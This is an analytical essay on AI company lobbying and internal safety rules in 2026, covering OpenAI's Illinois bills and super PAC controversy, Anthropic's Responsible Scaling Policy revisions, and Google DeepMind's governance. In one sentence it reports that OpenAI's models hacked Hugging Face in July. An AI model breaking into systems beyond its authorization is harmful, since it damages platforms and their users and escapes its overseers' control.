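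That week OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill sponsored by Senator Mary Edly-Allen. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Moore (2026) that the company supported the bill, as reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*. An Anthropic lobbyist told a Senate committee that Anthropic supported it too. Both companies had hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, and had joined the private discussions that led to the Senate's package of AI bills.

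The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the terms of SB 315, which differ from those of SB 3444 on almost every important point:

| | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Property damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Published safety framework | Condition of the legal shield | Mandatory for large developers from 2028 |
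| Independent audit | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Penalties | None for failing to publish | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Lawsuits | Bars claims unless the developer was at least reckless | Creates no new right to sue |

The companies made a real concession in accepting the audit requirement. New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, originally had one, but legislators removed it because of industry opposition, according to Transformer. Edly-Allen had earlier sponsored a stricter bill than SB 315, with extra protections for children who use chatbots, and Anthropic had supported the House version. She switched to SB 315 after what she called "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations. Moore does not report who set the red lines.

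The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously in late May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. SB 3444 never left committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026).

### Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in announced backing. Brockman and his wife, Anna, pledged $50 million, half for 2025 and half for 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. In 2025 the super PAC and an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, spent $10 million on a campaign for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws.

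The best-known target of the super PAC, Leading the Future, was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that the super PAC spent about $8.2 million against him and that groups favoring AI safeguards spent more than $19 million to support him. Bores narrowly lost his primary in June. Leading the Future says it supports federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation.

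Brockman said he gave the money in a personal capacity. Lehane's role made it harder to separate the group from OpenAI. He was among those who advised on creating the super PAC. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that people in AI policy circles also believe he picked Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when asked. OpenAI said Lehane was consulted at the start but is no longer involved. Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way."

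In May employees confronted Lehane at a meeting that one of them described to Transformer as tense. They asked OpenAI to clarify its relationship with the super PAC, and some had also complained to global affairs about the company's own policy decisions. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a public statement on June 1, as Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*.

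OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and promised to be transparent if that changed. It said it did not direct Leading the Future "or have visibility into their operations," and that no outside political group spoke for it. It also criticized astroturfing (disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one). Two technical researchers, Jason Wolfe and Shantanu Jain, welcomed the statement. Wolfe said he disliked a lot of what he had heard about the super PAC, and Jain said staff could now show the post to congressional aides.

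Transformer then published text messages that conflict with OpenAI's account. On May 3, Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, wrote that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them." He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say," although they dealt directly with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat. A spokesperson for Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never given money to the super PAC or any affiliate, and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made its decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to or been involved with Build American AI.

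Leamer may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, whose donations to the super PAC appear in federal filings. That would reconcile most of the statements about money, but outsiders cannot check it because Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors. Even if so, the head of an affiliated group thought of OpenAI as a funder with influence, which is what employees had worried about. The June 1 statement also left out Lehane's part in setting up the super PAC. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors had run anonymous fake accounts on X, a tactic much like those OpenAI had just criticized.

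On June 11 Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become "so much of a distraction for people here." He said that he and his wife, who had given $25 million, had "no plans to donate more at this time." He did not announce the change publicly, and it became known only when The New York Times reported it on September 30, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

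By mid-July, seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who favor stricter safety rules. Research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe gave $200,000 of this. He told Wired that his four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Wolfe and two other researchers, Julie Steele and Gabriel Wu, gave $5,000 each. Because most of the money came from one person, the total is a poor guide to how many people at OpenAI shared this view. Fearn reports that Guardrails had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, compared with $75.8 million for Leading the Future's main super PAC.

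Employee donations offer some broader evidence of disagreement. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other congressional candidates, according to a Transformer analysis that Fearn cites. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that the company's top-donating employees backed Bores while Brockman was funding the effort to defeat him. Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, one of the nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, suggested that the donations showed employees felt free to oppose their leaders.

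### Who had the leverage

Most of the objectors whom reporters named were technical researchers who pressed the global affairs team from outside it, so the episode is better evidence of the influence of technical staff than of policy staff. Technical researchers may have had more leverage because OpenAI needs them to build its models and its competitors would gladly hire them. Someone in global affairs may have argued privately against SB 3444 or Lehane's advice to the super PAC, but the published accounts do not identify anyone who did.

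Employee pressure probably mattered less in Illinois than outside criticism did. Experts had told Munis in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI gave up little by disowning the safe harbor. Anthropic's opposition hurt the bill by showing legislators that a leading developer would accept stricter rules, and it made OpenAI look worse than its closest competitor. Employees told the company they were disappointed, but there is no direct evidence that this caused OpenAI's change of position. Transformer suggested that OpenAI might have come to appreciate the stakes, or that Lehane might simply have been "reading the room."

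The case for employee influence is stronger with Leading the Future. Staff asked Lehane for a clarification in May and got one soon afterward, and Brockman said he had regrets partly because of the distraction to employees. But the second $25 million was already late. The super PAC had told The New York Times in February that the money would arrive in the first quarter, and it had not arrived by the end of March. The May meeting cannot explain that delay, though earlier complaints might. Brockman also had his own doubts, and said in a May interview with The Wall Street Journal that he did not agree with all of the group's spending.

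Lovely credits employees in the headline, while Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. As a rival super PAC, Guardrails had an interest in claiming a victory. Staff pressure most likely helped turn a late payment into a decision to stop. News of the employees' donations to Guardrails came a month after Brockman's message, so it cannot have prompted the decision.

The practical results were limited. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and had plenty of other money. Its messaging softened, but it continued to fund candidates who opposed strict regulation. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after the bill passed, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its co-author. An OpenAI researcher called the first endorsement "a possible sign of improvement," according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is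 backfiring*. The June 1 statement committed OpenAI to disclosure if it began making political donations, but left its executives free to donate and advise as they liked.

### Reverse federalism

OpenAI supported SB 315 as part of "reverse federalism," Lehane's plan to turn similar state laws into a national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* also describes this plan. OpenAI has suggested that SB 315, the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 could also serve as models for a federal law.

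OpenAI wanted uniform rules in both April and May. In April Niedermeyer warned about a patchwork of state rules, and in May O'Leary praised the state laws because together they made "a de facto nationwide approach." The company did change its mind, or at least its public position, about what the uniform rules should contain. A prospective employee can therefore learn little from OpenAI's support for a national standard about how strict a standard it wants.

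Several law firms take a favorable view of the result. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have in effect created a national framework, as does Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Akerman argues that SB 315 is important because it is deliberately modest and covers risks that few people would leave unregulated.

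State laws may also give safety advocates more leverage in Congress, because each stronger law raises the standard a federal replacement would have to meet to win their support. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that backed all three bills, told Transformer that advocates "have a stronger hand to play" once such laws exist. Illinois lets companies comply through an equivalent federal standard only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. Congress could still override the state laws with a weaker federal law.

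One skeptic, Stan (2026), argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's requests to states and to Congress are consistent once one asks who writes the rules. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once fought. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might be partly meant to prevent a catastrophe, but could also hinder competitors. It could improve OpenAI's image after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

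The worry about competitors applies less to small startups, which are largely exempt because the heaviest duties in all three laws fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Stan's objection is stronger, since OpenAI did help negotiate SB 315, but OpenAI did not write the law alone. The Secure AI Project had supported the bill from its first version, and the final law includes audits that industry had kept out of New York's law.

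### Lehane's plans after the midterms

In November Lehane described a broader campaign to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Behind the Curtain*. He said that after the midterm elections OpenAI would push Congress for "speed limits," meaning mandatory safeguards on the most powerful AI systems. Since August his team had been collecting proposals, including help for workers, international standards, and state legislation giving residents a say in how companies build data centers. OpenAI wanted to rename data centers "AI compute campuses."

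Politico published Lehane's memo, "2028: The AI Election," on November 2, the day before the midterms. He listed five groups of questions for presidential candidates: safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and competition with China. He recommended a "third path" between people who would let AI advance without speed limits and people who would leave it to "a self-appointed elite." He cited polling in which 53% of voters wanted AI development to continue with stronger safeguards and 24% wanted a pause (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*).

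Lehane also warned candidates against supporting a moratorium on data centers, which he wrote could be "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq." A moratorium would restrict the computing power that OpenAI needs to train and sell its models. The memo combines a proposal to regulate OpenAI's most powerful systems with an argument against a measure that would slow its growth. Staff who join global affairs to work on regulating those systems should expect to help oppose measures like the moratorium too.

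## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: company safety rules and positions on AI laws

The 2026 disputes at OpenAI were mostly about laws and elections. Policy staff can also change their own company's practices. The best-documented example is Anthropic's safety framework.

### How safety frameworks work

A safety framework sets out the safeguards a company should have if its model has certain dangerous capabilities. The company tests, for example, whether the model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, and each company can rewrite its own.

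The idea for company safety frameworks came partly from outside the companies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls developing it in 2023 with METR, then called ARC Evals. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration" (Anthropic, 2023). OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

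*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic and says many modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Anthropic's example was not the only cause, because the British government was also asking for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Staff specialists draft the risk assessments, but the chief executive and the officer decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

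Karnofsky, who began working on the policy full-time in January 2025, believes it has made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) on chemical and biological weapons. By his account, researchers built filters for this purpose largely because of pressure from the policy. Making the filters work then required engineers, staff who handled customer complaints, and the partners who sell Claude on other platforms. The officer met regularly with many departments to keep them working toward the same goal.

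Karnofsky is less sure that the goal deserved so much effort. He also thinks the policy's emphasis on preventing model theft may have drawn attention away from routine security. He is defending a project he helped create, but these admissions make his account more believable.

### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

The version now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), differs from the first on the point that made the first famous:

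| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | Anthropic promises delay only if it clearly leads, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards that it has not matched |
| Rivals' conduct | Other companies' dangerous models do not make Anthropic's acceptable | Anthropic will not commit to its strictest recommendations alone |
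| Future safeguards | Anthropic will define tests for each level of danger before training models at the level below | Developers should make "a strong argument" that risks are low, with no fixed list of controls |
| Public reporting | A model card for each significant new model | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic had started loosening the policy well before 2026. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) records that its latest tests at the time had been three days late, and argues that rushing made tests worse. The same revision let Anthropic relax its rules if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, which the first version had allowed only in an "extreme emergency".

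In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance. In May, the month it first put its security standard into effect, it changed the standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come through jailbreaks. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

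The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Karnofsky had pushed for it for about a year and led the rewrite. He argued that the old policy would soon require Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed attackers, and that the company could not manage this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very burdensome safeguards.

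Critics objected more to how Anthropic had described the earlier policy than to this reasoning. Anthropic had called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission to the British government. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

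Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already revised theirs in 2025 to say that their safeguards might depend on what other developers did, so Anthropic was partly following its rivals.

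The newer policy is stricter about disclosure. Anthropic must now let outside experts review its Risk Reports in some circumstances, and the Trust approves the reviewers. Staff can report violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns. But the July revision loosened one requirement, so that unredacted reports must go to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

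One threshold in the new rules, tested within months, concerns AI that speeds up AI research so much that progress doubles. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that five days later, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on forecasts about future models, which outsiders could not check because it had withheld them.

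Under the old policy, roughly the same threshold would have required protection against state-backed attackers. The current policy requires security research, closer monitoring of the company's own AI development, and better testing of its safeguards. Anthropic completed part of the testing work in October, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had nevertheless delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This supports Karnofsky's view that a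 company can act cautiously without a binding commitment. But Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, and outsiders can point to little that would require Anthropic to delay again.

Karnofsky clearly changed the company's rules, though few policy employees have his standing or his family tie to its president. He used his influence to remove the promise that many outside supporters valued most, because he thought this would reduce risk. Someone who takes a job writing safety rules may, in good faith, end up arguing for looser ones.

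### SB 1047

Williams and Freund add that if the real problem is competition between companies, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. The first major test of Anthropic's position on regulation was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety protocols, and the attorney general could enforce it. Under amendments described by a California State Assembly committee, a new Frontier Model Division would oversee the rules and developers would need outside audits from 2028.

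In July 2024 Anthropic told Wiener it would support the bill if he amended it substantially. It wanted the state to stop prescribing safety measures in advance and to "focus the bill on holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes." It argued that fixed rules were too inflexible while companies were still learning what worked. A reader who quoted this passage in *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?* found it "particularly concerning." A lawsuit comes too late for the victims of a catastrophe, and the company responsible may not be able to pay for the damage.

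Legislators gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. They dropped the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). They also required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that models were safe, a change listed in IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Anthropic still disliked that another state agency kept the power to set binding requirements for auditors.

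On August 21 Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that SB 1047's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," though he was not certain. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) argued that linking published protocols to liability gave companies an incentive to think about foreseeable risks. OpenAI, which opposed the bill, said regulation should be federal. Kokotajlo and Saunders replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed an actual bill. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

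Anthropic's lobbying weakened the bill. It also led to a letter in which a leading developer told Newsom that the compliance burden was "feasible," contradicting the industry's main complaint. Supporters of the bill could reasonably have considered this a good trade if the bill had become law.

Anthropic has since come to favor stricter enforcement. In 2026 it opposed the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444, which fits its earlier preference for holding companies responsible after harm occurs. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would apply before any harm occurs, including mandatory risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

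### SB 53, the RAISE Act and a $20 million donation

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

Williams and Freund write that company frameworks were a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Karnofsky had hoped for this in 2023, and Kokotajlo recalled a similar plan at OpenAI. The three laws are good evidence that people who write internal rules can influence legislation. They are also an example of agenda-setting, and because SB 53 was based on what companies were already doing, it required little new from Anthropic.

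Anthropic dropped its pause commitment five months after SB 53. The law did not prevent this because the company meets its legal duties through a separate document, so it remains free to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic was less supportive of the RAISE Act at first. In June 2025 its cofounder Jack Clark wrote on X that the bill might impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which would endanger smaller companies. Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, told TechCrunch that this criticism "misses the mark" because he had written the bill to exclude small companies. His argument was stronger, since the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Anthropic supported the amended version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December.

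In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political nonprofit that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. An affiliated super PAC later backed Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's other sponsor, against the campaign funded by Leading the Future. Anthropic announced the gift and made it as a company, so its staff did not face the uncertainty over whose money was involved that troubled OpenAI employees. But Anthropic's policy employees now work for a company that spends directly on elections, which OpenAI says it has never done.

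### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he thought was damaging startups. Clark, whose essay about his fears of AI had prompted the post, told Bloomberg he found it perplexing.

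Amodei replied in a public statement a week later that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not acted. He pointed out that the law exempted smaller companies, and that hurting startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had kept advocating regulation even when this led to accusations of regulatory capture.

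Sacks's charge does not fit the state laws well because of these exemptions. Even the Responsible Scaling Policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. Anthropic does gain a small advantage from rules like SB 53, because it already had a published framework and some of its large competitors had more to change. Any company that adopted a good practice early would have the same advantage.

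Other proposals would help Anthropic more. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls, which restrict the supply of advanced chips to Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He also wants to slow all frontier AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed this, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

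A limit's effect on competitors depends on its form. A cap on how capable any model may be would let other companies catch up with the leader, whereas a cap on how fast each company may improve would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Evaluators and audits would also cost small frontier developers proportionally more than large ones, unless the law exempted small developers.

Amodei argues that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling," so that states could set stricter rules. This position is hard to explain as self-interest, because a company trying to lock in rules that suited it would more likely want federal law to override the states. Regulatory capture also requires a result that harms the public, and Sacks did not show one. Still, Anthropic's interests and its safety arguments often coincide, so a policy employee there would need to judge each proposal separately.

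Anthropic lost a major customer in 2026 because of its own rules. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk," and Anthropic sued in March. Anthropic's decision to keep its written rules under heavy pressure should encourage people who write such rules, but its policy staff then had to work with an administration that was treating their employer as a security threat. The company still kept some influence. Amodei notes that a White House accord with AI companies later in the year advocated steps similar to the outside evaluators he had proposed.

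### Google DeepMind

Google appears to set Google DeepMind's public positions on legislation. Google sent Wiener a letter of concern about SB 1047, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in 2025, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, presented the company's recommendations. Google DeepMind has policy staff who talk to governments, but there is no well-known case of the laboratory publicly disagreeing with Google about a bill.

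Google DeepMind's governance staff have a clearer role in its internal rules. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded GovAI before joining the company, helped introduce the Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels," at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Nobody at Google DeepMind has published an account like Karnofsky's of what the framework changed inside the company, so its practical effect is hard to judge.

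The best-documented attempt by employees to change Google DeepMind's conduct concerned military work, and it failed. In May 2024 nearly 200 employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organizations. In August TIME reported that they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the new principles and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

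This is weak evidence about policy jobs, because most of the signatories were anonymous and the published accounts do not include the number who worked on governance. It is also unclear whether any governance staff objected to the new principles before Google adopted them. A candidate for a policy job at Google DeepMind would have to ask its current and former staff, especially about whether the laboratory has ever persuaded Google to change its position on a bill.
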